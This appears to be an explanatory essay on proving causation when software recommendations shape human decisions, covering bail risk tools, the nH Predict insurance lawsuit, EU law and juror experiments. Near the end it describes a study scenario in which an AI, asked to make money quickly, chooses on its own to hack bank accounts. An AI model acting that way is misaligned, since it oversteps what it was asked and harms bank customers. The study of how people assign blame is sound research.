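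In Imai and colleagues' analysis, 494 of 943 people (52.4%) received a signature bond and committed no new crime when the judge had no printout, compared with 503 of 948 (53.1%) when the judge had one. Unnecessary cash bail therefore fell by an estimated 0.7 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Using slightly updated data and a more refined estimate, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's accuracy.

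The tool alone did worse than the judge. No court let it decide by itself, so its error rate can only be bounded, but the bounds were narrow enough to show that it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. For non-white arrestees, its total error rate was also significantly higher. It did not significantly reduce the opposite error, a signature bond followed by a new crime. The judge did better if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as that error. At lower ratios the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool did not do better at any ratio that Ben-Michael and colleagues tried.

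Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when given the tool's inputs. Neither result is a good guide to current AI models, because the tool is a simple points formula, Llama 3 is far less capable than the models of 2026, and neither had the police officer's account that the judge read.

That paper covers only about 40% of the trial's cases. The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers the whole trial, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, 58% received signature bonds when the judge had no printout and 45% when the judge had one. But among everyone in the trial, 27% committed a new crime when the judge had no printout and 28% when the judge had one. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly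 either.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores did not separate risky people from safe ones very well, and the bail decision itself may have little effect on how people behave. They estimate that the decision would change whether a defendant misbehaves for only about 5% of people. Someone could therefore argue "it would have happened anyway" twice in one case, first about the judge's decision and then about what the defendant did afterward.

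According to a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, the county began printing the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody in January 2020, before these results were available. After that, the county no longer had a random group of cases to show what its judges would do without the assessment.

### The chance that the recommendation made the difference

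Suppose the tool recommended cash bail for a man, and the judge saw the recommendation and imposed cash bail. The trial shows how often judges impose cash bail on people like him with and without the recommendation, but not what this judge would have done in his case without it.

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) express the but-for test as the **probability of necessity**, which is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a supposed cause, given that both occurred. Here the supposed cause is showing the judge the recommendation, and the outcome is cash bail.

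Let p₁ be the rate of cash bail when the judge sees a recommendation of cash bail, and p₀ the rate when the tool recommends it but the judge does not see it. If assignment is random and p₁ is at least as large as p₀, the probability of necessity (PN) lies between two bounds:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

In Dane County:

- p₁ = 173/335 = 51.6%
- p₀ = 149/344 = 43.3%
- The lower bound is (51.6 − 43.3)/51.6, or about 16%.
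- The upper bound is 51.6/51.6, or 100%, because 51.6 is smaller than 100 − 43.3 = 56.7.

To see why the range is so wide, imagine 1,000 people for whom the tool recommends cash bail. The judge would impose it on about 433 of them without seeing the recommendation and on about 516 after seeing it. The table shows two very different ways to produce those totals.

| What the judge would do | Recommendation never pushes the judge the other way | Recommendation does so as often as the totals allow |
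|---|---|---|
| Impose cash bail either way | 433 | 0 |
| Impose it only after seeing the recommendation | 83 | 516 |
| Impose it only without seeing the recommendation | 0 | 433 |
| Choose a signature bond either way | 484 | 51 |
| Probability of necessity | 16% | 100% |

In the last column, the recommendation reverses the judge's decision in 949 of 1,000 cases. That is hard to believe, but the trial cannot rule it out, because each case was heard only once, either with the recommendation or without it.

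The figure is exactly 16% under an assumption that Tian and Pearl call monotonicity. Here it means that seeing a recommendation of cash bail never leads the judge to give a signature bond to someone who would otherwise have received cash bail. This assumption is plausible but may not hold. The printout also contained the scores, and a judge inclined to impose cash bail might choose a signature bond instead on seeing that the tool had not flagged a risk of violence. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the printout made decisions more lenient for women, whatever their level of risk.

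Neither Tian and Pearl nor Ben-Michael and colleagues make this calculation, which puts the trial's counts into the general formula. The 16% also leaves out sampling error, which is considerable with fewer than 700 cases, and a conventional 95% interval runs from about 2% to 28%. A high probability of necessity would not show that anyone had been wronged, because cash bail is not in itself a wrong and the judge may have had good reasons to impose it.

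### More likely than not

In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that his version of events is more than 50% likely to be true. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often turned this standard into a rule about relative risk, the rate of an outcome with the supposed cause divided by the rate without it. If the relative risk is above 2 and nothing else distorts the comparison, the probability of necessity must be above 50%. The relative risk in Dane County is 51.6/43.3, or about 1.2.

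A relative risk below 2 does not prove that the probability of necessity is below 50%, however, because the upper bound is still 100%. For the probability to reach 50%, 258 of the 516 people who received cash bail must have received it because of the recommendation. The difference in rates accounts for 83 of them. The other 175 would have to be offset by 175 people whom the judge spared cash bail *because* the tool recommended it. That is about four in ten of the 433 people who would have received cash bail without the tool. A judge who generally moved towards the tool's advice is unlikely to have reacted against it so often, so a typical person in this group would probably have received cash bail without the recommendation.

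The counts alone don't strictly prove either side's case, though, so a court with no other evidence might have to decide based on who bears the burden of proof. The 50% rule also gives everyone in the group the same result. If the true figure is 16% and all 516 people sued on these statistics, all would lose, including the 83 who would otherwise have received signature bonds.

More specific evidence can raise the lower bound. Among people with a score of 5 for new crime, the rates in the final report imply that 55% received cash bail when the judge had the printout and 42% when the judge did not. The lower bound for this group is 13/55, or about 24%, which is higher but still far below 50%.

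An official's remarks at a hearing may be better evidence about that case than any of these averages. PBS Wisconsin reported a Dane County hearing in which the prosecution asked for a $300 cash bond and the defence for a signature bond. The officer called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond. The advice probably tipped the decision in the defendant's favour. A similar note by a caseworker in a benefit file would be better evidence about that claim than a trial of 1,000 other claims.

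### Hiding a recommendation and reversing it

The trial compared a judge who sees a recommendation with a judge who does not, so it tested the effect of deploying the tool. The but-for test for the tool's output instead compares what the judge did with what the judge would have done if the tool had recommended a signature bond for the same man.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024, revised November 2026) offer a way to distinguish these in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*. They describe a reviewer by the decision she would make in each of three situations: the program recommends against an action, makes no recommendation, or recommends the action. This gives eight possible patterns, which they sort into four types.

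| Type | How the reviewer responds |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Makes the same decision in all three situations |
| Comply | Follows whichever recommendation she receives |
| Defy | Does the opposite of whatever the program recommends |
| Change | Makes one decision if there is no recommendation, and the opposite one if there is any recommendation at all |

They then assume that a recommendation can only move a reviewer towards what it recommends, which is another version of monotonicity.

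A judge might impose cash bail unaided but comply with either recommendation. If the tool recommends cash bail, showing the recommendation makes no difference to this judge's decision, so the trial correctly counts the judge among those who would impose cash bail "either way". But the tool's output did make a difference, because the judge would have chosen a signature bond if the tool had recommended one. On McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption, the probability that the output was necessary is therefore at least as high as the 16% for showing it, and could be much higher. To measure it, the court would have had to randomise the content of the recommendations and show judges some that the tool had not made, which would be hard to justify when someone's liberty is at stake.

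The same limit applies to the benefit claim. An office could hide the program's recommendation in a random half of claims to estimate how often its caseworkers would refuse without it. But that would not show whether this caseworker would have paid the man if the recommendation had been correct.

Researchers can vary recommendations more freely in an online experiment. McLaughlin and Spiess had 1,083 people each make 25 decisions about invented job applicants. Participants knew what role each applicant wanted, and a program had data on the applicant's personality type. Both affected whether the applicant was good. Some participants worked alone, and the others received recommendations from one of four programs.

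| Help received | Correct decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Program designed to be as accurate as possible by itself | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Program designed for the applicants people were unsure about | 81.6% | 25.6% |

The two other programs sometimes made no recommendation. Participants who used them got about 79% and 80% of decisions right and went against 23.5% and 28.2% of the recommendations. Much of this disagreement was sensible. Every applicant for an engineering role was good, and participants often overruled the program when it recommended rejecting one. A less accurate program was more useful as an adviser because the most accurate one did not account for what people already knew.

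These figures do not measure how often the advice changed a decision. Someone who followed the advice might have made the same decision without it, as the Dane County judge usually did. Each participant also decided each applicant's case only once, so the experiment can compare groups but not the same person's decisions on a case with and without the advice. A reviewer who records a provisional decision before seeing the advice provides both, but recording it may make her less willing to change it.

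McLaughlin and Spiess warn that a reviewer's response to a recommendation depends on the program's whole pattern of recommendations. If a program recommends hiring everybody, its advice about one applicant carries less weight. This applies to all such evidence, so the 16% from Dane County describes how certain officials responded to one tool in the late 2010s. It would be a poor estimate for a benefit office, or even for the same court with a better program.

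### When the program narrows the choice

A reviewer can ignore a recommendation, but some programs limit which options the reviewer can choose. The shortlist program that Straitouri and colleagues studied ranks the possible labels for a picture and keeps the top one, plus any others that score above a threshold. At the loosest setting, the list contains every label, so the person effectively decides alone.

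The researchers count harm only where the person would have been right alone. They start from answers that people gave without help and consider how the list would have affected those answers. Richens and colleagues' formula, applied here, would start from answers given with the program, so someone would have to deploy the program, and perhaps cause the harm, to measure that harm.

If the correct label is missing from the list, anyone who would have been right alone is certain to be wrong. The harder case is a list that includes the correct label. It might still mislead someone, for example by making a wrong label stand out. Straitouri and colleagues consider two assumptions about this, both of which compare a long list with a shorter one drawn from it, where the correct label is on both:

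- **Counterfactual monotonicity:** anyone who would choose the correct label from the longer list would also choose it from the shorter one.
- **Interventional monotonicity:** for each kind of picture, people are on average at least as likely to choose the correct label from the shorter list.

Counterfactual monotonicity is about the same person in two situations, so no experiment can check it. If it holds, a list that includes the correct label never harms anyone, and the rate of harm equals the share of cases in which the person was right without the list and the list omits the correct label. One can then calculate the harm before anyone uses the program.

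Interventional monotonicity is weaker, and an experiment can check it by giving different lists to different people. But because it concerns only averages, a list could mislead some people as long as it helped at least as many others. It therefore gives only bounds:

- **Lower bound:** the share of cases in which the person was right alone and the correct label is missing.
- **Upper bound:** the lower bound plus the share in which the person was *wrong* alone and the correct label is on the list.

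The upper bound on harm rises with the number of people who would have been wrong alone, even though the program cannot harm them. When the correct label is on the list, people make no more mistakes with the list than without it, so the number who would have been wrong alone limits how many could be wrong with the list. At worst, all of those mistakes are made by people who would have been right alone, and everyone who would have been wrong alone gets the answer right.

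For example, suppose people working alone label 770 of 1,000 pictures correctly. The list omits the correct label for 50 pictures, 30 of which they had labelled correctly. Of the other 950, they had labelled 210 wrongly. The lower bound is 30 in 1,000, or 3%, and the upper bound is 30 + 210 = 240 in 1,000, or 24%. Straitouri and colleagues found that the gap was often large in their data too. As with the bail recommendation, getting a single number requires an assumption that nobody can test.

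They used two datasets of deliberately blurred or distorted pictures, with 16 possible labels. In one, 145 people had made 32,431 predictions without help, and they used a statistical model to estimate how accurate those people would have been with the lists. In the other, 2,751 people had made 194,407 predictions using actual lists. The main results assume counterfactual monotonicity.

Every setting that removed any labels caused some harm. On the pictures in the main results, people alone were right about 77% of the time, and well-chosen lists made them more accurate. But the settings with the highest accuracy harmed more than 1% of cases, so keeping harm below 1% meant accepting more mistakes overall. The pictures came from a single benchmark, and the measure treats every wrong label as equally bad, so the size of the trade-off could be quite different for medical diagnoses or benefit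 claims.

Straitouri and colleagues suggest that designers could reduce harm further by considering how similar the program's mistakes are to people's. In the benefit office, this could have the same perverse result as a program that copies the caseworker. If a list left out "pay in full" only for claims she would have refused anyway, it would count as harmless, even though she could no longer pay the man if she noticed her mistake.

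## Insurance denials that a program forecasts and a doctor signs

Few organisations have a randomised comparison like Dane County's, so when someone sues over a decision that a program helped to make, the court usually has to rely on ordinary office records. One example is *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, a federal lawsuit in Minnesota in which elderly patients claim that the insurer let a forecasting program called nH Predict determine when to stop paying for their care. The insurer replies that a doctor made every refusal. No court has yet decided who is right.

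The patients had Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. These plans can cover a stay in a skilled nursing facility after a patient leaves hospital. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about three weeks of skilled nursing care that July and then stopped. His family says they then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for his care until he died a year later.

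### What the program forecasts and who refuses

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. It estimates how long a patient will stay in the facility, how much function she will regain, how much therapy and help at home she will need, and how likely she is to return to hospital. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the tool makes these estimates by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients.

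The patients allege that UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which manages this care, treated the estimated length of stay as a limit. They say it set targets to keep stays within 1% of the forecast, a figure they take from the medical news outlet STAT, and disciplined or fired employees who deviated. The company denies the allegation. For a 20-day forecast, 1% is less than five hours, so a target applied to each patient would leave staff almost no discretion. If the target applied to an employee's average, she could let one patient stay longer by moving another out sooner.

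By the company's account, its care coordinators, about 2,000 staff such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether the plan covers a patient's care, she refers the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians. The company says that only these doctors refuse coverage and that they do so without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators stopped using it for prior authorisation (approval before a stay begins) in May 2023. During a stay, they use it to plan the patient's discharge and to help choose when to review the case.

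According to the judge's 2025 ruling, the company denied "any use of nH Predict". In the 2026 memorandum, the company accepts that coordinators use the program and denies only that anyone uses it to refuse care.

A forecast could cause a refusal even if the doctor never looks at it. Suppose nH Predict forecasts a 14-day stay, so the coordinator reviews the case on day 14 and refers it to a doctor, who refuses further coverage. Without the forecast, the coordinator would have reviewed the case on day 20, and the doctor would have refused then. The doctor judges independently either way, but the patient loses six days of coverage because of the forecast. Wright and Puppe object to treating the exact time of an injury as part of the injury, but here the date of the refusal determines how much coverage the patient loses. Carolyn Williams, another patient in the lawsuit, reportedly paid $380 for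 each day that her plan did not cover.

A forecast might also lead a coordinator to refer a patient she would otherwise have approved. The arrangement then resembles joint approval, because the patient loses coverage only if the coordinator refers the case and the doctor denies it. The company says that coordinators choose review dates by their own clinical judgment and that federal law requires periodic assessments anyway. This may limit how much the forecasts matter, but the doctors' independence cannot establish how much they matter, because that depends on what the coordinators would have done without them.

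### The course of the lawsuit

The patients sued in November 2023 and eventually made seven claims under state law. None of the patients had completed the appeals that Medicare requires before a lawsuit, but Judge John Tunheim excused this in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). For that ruling, he assumed, as the patients alleged, that the insurer issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and that it paid the few claims that got close to the final stage of appeal.

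The judge then dismissed five of the seven claims, including insurance bad faith and an Oregon claim of negligence per se, which treats violating a statute as negligence. He dismissed them because federal Medicare law already regulates how plans decide coverage and displaces state law on that subject. He did not find that the company had been careful, or that its doctors would have denied the patients coverage anyway.

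The judge allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealthcare had promised in the plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care. The judge reasoned that a court needs only basic contract principles to decide whether the company kept that promise.

The company then proposed to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in decisions about the named patients' care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. Her *Order* (2026) of 9 March, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, gave the patients much of what they wanted. It required the company to produce documents going back to January 2017, two and a half years before the company began using nH Predict, about the program's goals, the savings the company expected from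 buying naviHealth, the pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors, and the work of an internal AI review board. The company did not have to produce the program's source code and data. The judge decided only that the documents she ordered were relevant, and left for later whether nH Predict determines coverage.

In August 2026 the company asked to add a defence about insurance prices. The magistrate judge allowed it on 1 September and gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Minute Entry*, 2026). The latest major filing on Georgetown Law's health litigation tracker, as archived on 12 October, was a scheduling order of 18 September. The tracker listed no ruling on whether the case could proceed as a class action or on who should win.

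UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, sets out 23 defences. None of them expressly states that the doctors would have refused coverage without nH Predict. Three come close:

- Some patients want coverage for treatment that their plans do not cover.
- Some patients have suffered no actual injury.
- The patients' circumstances are too individual to combine in one case.

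It is not surprising that the company doesn't make this defence explicitly, because it says its doctors made the decisions and so has no need to argue about what they would have decided. If the court finds that nH Predict made the decisions, the company could still argue from the first two defences that the patients lost nothing. The first defence resembles the version of the benefit case in which the man had too much in savings.

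### Evidence that a review was independent

Proof that a doctor reviewed the file properly does not show that she would have refused coverage without the forecast, because even a careful doctor might have followed it. A doctor who reviewed the file carelessly might also have refused after a careful review. Different kinds of evidence are therefore needed to show how she decided and what she would have decided otherwise.

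| Evidence | What it can show about a group | What it can show about one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Denial rates before and after the program arrived | How many extra refusals it caused, if nothing else changed | Only an average probability |
| Refusals that cluster on the forecast date | Forecasts affected when coverage ended | Weak support if her coverage ended on that date |
| Time spent per file | Whether doctors could have read the records | Whether her doctor could have read hers |
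| How often doctors approve referred cases | Whether referral practically guarantees refusal | Very little |
| Targets and discipline | Why staff might follow the forecast | More if a manager put pressure on staff about her stay |
| A second review without the forecast | The share of patients whom other doctors would also refuse | What another doctor would have decided |

Magistrate Judge Elkins cited the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) as confirming that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. If nothing else had changed, more than half of the later denials would not have happened under the old system. That would meet the "more likely than not" standard for a typical patient who was denied.

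But naviHealth and its program arrived together in July 2019, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of the forecasts from that of new staff and procedures. The insurer might also have become stricter for other reasons. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) mentioned documents indicating that insurers sought ways to refuse more of this expensive care. An insurer with that aim could have both introduced a forecasting program and told its doctors to be stricter. Axios' *Senate report hits Medicare Advantage plans* (2024) adds that UnitedHealthcare's prior authorisation denial rates rose every year as it introduced automated processes. A rise over several years is harder to attribute to one program than a single jump would be.

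The company says naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term acute care hospitals. If refusals rose just as fast there, the forecasts probably did not cause the rise at skilled nursing facilities. The patients may struggle to make this comparison, because the magistrate judge held that policy documents about those other facilities were irrelevant to the contract claims.

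By the company's own timeline, coordinators stopped using nH Predict for prior authorisation in May 2023 but kept using it during stays. If prior authorisation refusals then fell but refusals during stays did not, that would suggest that the forecasts had mattered. UnitedHealth Group admits that it refused prior authorisation to two of the patients, William Hull in July 2023 and Darlene Buckner that November. If that timeline is correct, it refused both of them without using nH Predict. Buckner won an appeal three days later, so a refusal made without a forecast may still be a mistake.

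Records of how long a doctor spent on a file are better evidence of how she decided. If she spent two minutes on a 200-page file, she cannot have read it, and must have relied on a summary, the forecast or habit. That would support a claim that she did not really decide the case, but it would not show that she would have approved coverage after an hour's reading. A long review doesn't prove that she decided independently, since she might have spent the hour looking for reasons to agree with the forecast.

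Override rates are easy to misread because medical directors see only the cases that coordinators refer. A doctor who refuses 95% of them might be deferring to the coordinators, or the coordinators might be referring only the weakest cases. Similarly, most of the judge's agreement with the tool in Dane County did not depend on seeing its advice. A more informative test would be whether doctors more often approve care for patients whose condition has changed since the forecast, for instance because of an infection. Refusals that cluster on forecast dates would not prove that doctors deferred to the program, because the forecasts help determine when doctors receive cases.

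Discipline mostly affects an earlier step, the coordinator's referral to the doctor. A coordinator who fears for her job might refer a patient as soon as the forecast stay runs out, and the doctor might know nothing about the pressure. Proof of this practice would explain how forecasts could cause refusals across the whole group. In one patient's case, a message telling the coordinator to end that patient's stay would be much stronger evidence. Staff who have learned how long managers want patients to stay might also keep ending stays early after the program is removed, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

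The patients rely heavily on the results of appeals. They allege that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed, which they call a 90% error rate. But they also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, a figure from a study of a different kind of insurance. If 10 out of 5,000 refused patients appeal and 9 win, we learn very little about the other 4,990. A high error rate also wouldn't show that the program was responsible for the errors, because if doctors reviewed every refusal, as the company says, the errors were theirs too.

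An appeal is more useful as evidence about the patient who made it, because a reviewer from an independent organisation considers the case within days. Even so, the outcome can change quickly. By the company's account, Frank Perry received a notice ending his coverage on 10 May 2023, and a reviewer overturned it on 13 May. He received another notice on 15 May and appealed twice, but both appeals failed. A failed appeal supports the argument that a doctor would have refused the patient anyway, although a reviewer who knows that the insurer has already refused may be inclined to agree with it.

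A second review without the forecast would come closest to showing what a human reviewer would have decided alone. The March 2026 order required the company to identify the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class. If the parties could also agree on access to those patients' records, independent doctors could decide each case as it stood on the day of the refusal, without seeing the forecast or the outcome. If they refused 180 of the 300, about 60% of the patients would probably have lost coverage anyway. This would show what other competent doctors would have done, which is closer to the second question in *Bolitho* than to the first. Learning what the original doctor would have done would require her notes or her decisions in similar cases without a forecast.

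### A promise that a clinician will decide

Under the contract claims, the patients may not have to show that a doctor would have approved their care. The plan documents promised that clinicians would make the decisions. If nH Predict made them, the company broke that promise even if a doctor would have refused every patient. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, writes that the judge avoided the conflict with Medicare law by separating the denial of benefits from the question of whether the company's use of AI contradicted its contract.

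Even if a doctor signed each denial, the company might not have kept its promise. The same sentence in the plan documents says that staff decide "based on the appropriateness of care", and the patients allege that the forecasts were the real basis. A doctor who signs every denial without reviewing it has arguably not made a decision. The company can reply that "clinical services staff" includes nurses, and that the sentence does not forbid them to use a forecast. The court may therefore have to decide how far a clinician can rely on a program and still count as the person who made the decision.

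What a doctor would have done also matters to damages. American contract law generally allows only nominal damages for a breach that caused no loss, so a patient whose claim a doctor would have denied anyway might win and receive almost nothing, as in *Lumba*. To compensate a patient for lost coverage, the court might also have to decide whether the patient was entitled to the care, which is the kind of Medicare question that led the judge to dismiss the other claims. The company raised a similar concern when it asked him to reconsider. He declined, but limited the contract claims to breaches of the plan documents' terms.

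One of the patients' measures of damages avoids this problem. In their *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they say that they overpaid for insurance because it did not include the review they were promised. They call the difference a "price premium". Someone who paid for a clinician's decision and did not get one has lost that difference, whatever the clinician would have decided. (As an alternative, the patients seek compensation for the breaches themselves.)

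This theory replaces one hypothetical question with another, which is how much the plan would have been worth without the promise. The answer may vary between patients. The patients say Glennette Kell paid $130 a month for her plan, but the company says it had no premium, in which case it is hard to see how she overpaid. The company also challenges this theory with the filed-rate doctrine, a defence it added in September. Broadly, the doctrine prevents courts from awarding damages that would in effect revise a price filed with a regulator.

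The man who applied for housing benefit has no such contract, so he could make a similar argument only if a statute or binding policy entitled him to a caseworker's decision. He could then complain that he did not get one, even though the caseworker would have refused him too.

### When someone reviews a biased recommendation

American employment law has a "cat's paw" rule for decision makers who act on someone else's biased advice. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011).

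Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and an army reservist, and two of his supervisors were hostile to his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had violated it. The hospital's vice president of human resources, who did not share their hostility, looked through his personnel file and fired him. Staub told her that the warning was based on a fabrication, but she did not ask the supervisor who gave it about his claim.

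A jury found for Staub. An appeal court overturned the verdict because the vice president had not relied wholly on the supervisors, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that an employer is liable if a supervisor acts out of hostility to military service, intends the employee to lose his job, and the act proximately causes the dismissal. The supervisors' acts could be a cause even though the vice president also used independent judgment. The court rejected the hospital's proposed rule that an independent investigation always breaks the causal connection. A biased report can remain a cause if the investigator takes it into account without finding that the dismissal was, "apart from the supervisor's recommendation, entirely justified".

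This resembles the result of the NESS test for a reviewer who signs the decision and counts the program's output among her reasons. Applied to a medical director, it would require her to go beyond reading the file and find grounds in the patient's records that justified the refusal without the forecast.

The rule does not transfer directly to programs, however, because it requires a hostile motive and an intention to cause the dismissal, and a forecast has neither. The closest equivalent would be a manager who set targets in order to end stays early, but even he would lack the kind of prejudice that the statute in *Staub* prohibits. That statute also has its own same-decision defence.

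### A score that counts as the decision

The European Union's Court of Justice treated reliance on a program differently in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. EU data protection law generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision.

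The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal. The judges reasoned that people would lose protection if only the lender's final step counted as the decision, because the lender might not have the information needed to explain the score, and the agency that had it would not be subject to the rule.

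Under this approach, the rule can still apply when a human signs the decision, and nobody has to work out what the lender would have done without the score. The test is how heavily lenders rely on the score in practice, so evidence about a whole group of decisions is directly relevant. A benefit office whose caseworkers nearly always follow the program's refusals could fall under the rule, even if they would have refused most of the same people without it. The court did not say how much reliance counts as "strong", though, and a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself prove reliance.

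The prohibition has exceptions, such as when a law authorises the automated decision and provides safeguards. A person who seeks compensation for a violation under EU data protection law must also show that it caused them damage. The man with the back payment might therefore establish that the office violated his rights and still face the argument that his caseworker would have refused him anyway.

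### Presuming the causal link

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes causation easier to prove in some cases. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court must presume the causal link in two situations:

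- The person has established that the product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- The person faces excessive difficulties in proving the link, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the link is likely. This can apply even after the manufacturer has disclosed evidence. (The court can presume the defect on similar grounds.)

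These rules had not taken effect as of early December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that manufacturers place on the market or put into service after that date. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have created a presumption linking a defendant's fault to an AI system's output, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

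The new directive covers death, personal injury, property damage and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a refused housing benefit would not qualify unless the refusal caused harm such as a medically recognised psychological injury. A patient who was sent home too early because of a defective program, then fell and broke a hip, would have a better case.

Manufacturers can rebut the presumptions. In the patient's case, the manufacturer might try to prove that a doctor would have sent her home on the same day without the program. The directive does not define a causal link, so national courts will probably have to decide whether that is a valid defense. Under the directive, another person's act or omission that contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. This rule would help her if a doctor carelessly signed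 the discharge, but it does not clearly cover a doctor who never saw her but would have made the same mistake.

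## How people assign blame when human and software make the same error

In the United States, jurors may have to decide whether a doctor who missed a diagnosis on a scan was careless. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how an AI system's reading of the same scan affects that decision. A radiologist might hope that jurors will excuse her because the AI made the same mistake. This reverses the case of the benefit refusal, in which the office wants to excuse its program because a person would have made the same mistake.

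*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes a study in which 1,334 American adults each read about a radiologist being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about the AI. Participants then answered one question: "Did the radiologist meet their duty of care to the patient?" The researchers counted "no" as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the results.

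| What participants read | Sided with the patient (brain bleed) | Sided with the patient (lung cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The AI clearly hurt the radiologist's defence when it found what she had missed. When it made the same mistake, it helped her little or not at all, and the differences of 6.3 and 1.7 percentage points could easily be due to chance. But with about 130 people per version, the experiment can't rule out a real effect. The brain bleed results are compatible with anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 6.

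In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think "AI is magic and gets everything perfect", and that error rates correct this impression. That would explain why participants forgave the radiologist more readily for ignoring an AI with many false alarms. It explains the shared mistake less convincingly, because if people thought the AI was nearly perfect, its failure to detect the bleed should already have suggested the bleed was hard to see.

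The 1% error rate may have helped the radiologist by making that inference explicit, but it is weaker evidence of the AI's skill than it sounds. If one scan in 100 contains a bleed, a program that calls every scan clear is also wrong in 1% of its all-clear results.

Participants judged only whether the radiologist was careless. A participant could answer that she met her duty of care and still believe her mistake caused the patient's injury.

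### Following the AI, or deciding first

An earlier experiment also found that people are more lenient towards a doctor who shares an AI's mistake than towards one who rejects its correct advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, recruited 2,000 American adults and analysed answers from 1,356. Participants read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's recommended dose of chemotherapy and whose treatment then harmed the patient. They rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

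When the AI recommended the standard dose, the average rating was 5.77 if the doctor accepted the advice and 3.87 if the doctor rejected it. When it recommended an unusual dose, the ratings were 5.09 and 4.55. Every doctor who accepted the advice made the same error as the AI. But the experiment had no version without an AI, so it can't show whether sharing the error was better for the doctor than making it alone.

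Bernstein's team also tested whether it matters when the radiologist sees the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about an AI that correctly flagged a brain bleed and a radiologist who concluded that there was none. When the radiologist read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it.

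The radiologist rejected the same correct warning in both versions, so participants were responding to the difference in procedure. A first reading, like a caseworker's provisional decision, may therefore protect the reviewer and give a court evidence.

### The same role for a human and an AI

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado asked participants to read about a bank robbery by computer and rate, from 0 to 100, how much a human and an AI each caused it and deserved blame. Participants also rated how likely the theft would have been without each one's contribution.

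In the first study, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided to hack bank accounts. They rated the AI as more of a cause than the user (80 versus 42) and more blameworthy (78 versus 45). But only the AI had chosen to commit a crime, so this result does not show how people judge a human and an AI that make the same choice.

Two further studies, each with about 160 people, allow that comparison. In the second study, some participants read that the user had explicitly told the AI to hack the bank, while others read the vaguer request. The third study swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. About 55 people read each original version below, and about 80 read each swapped version.

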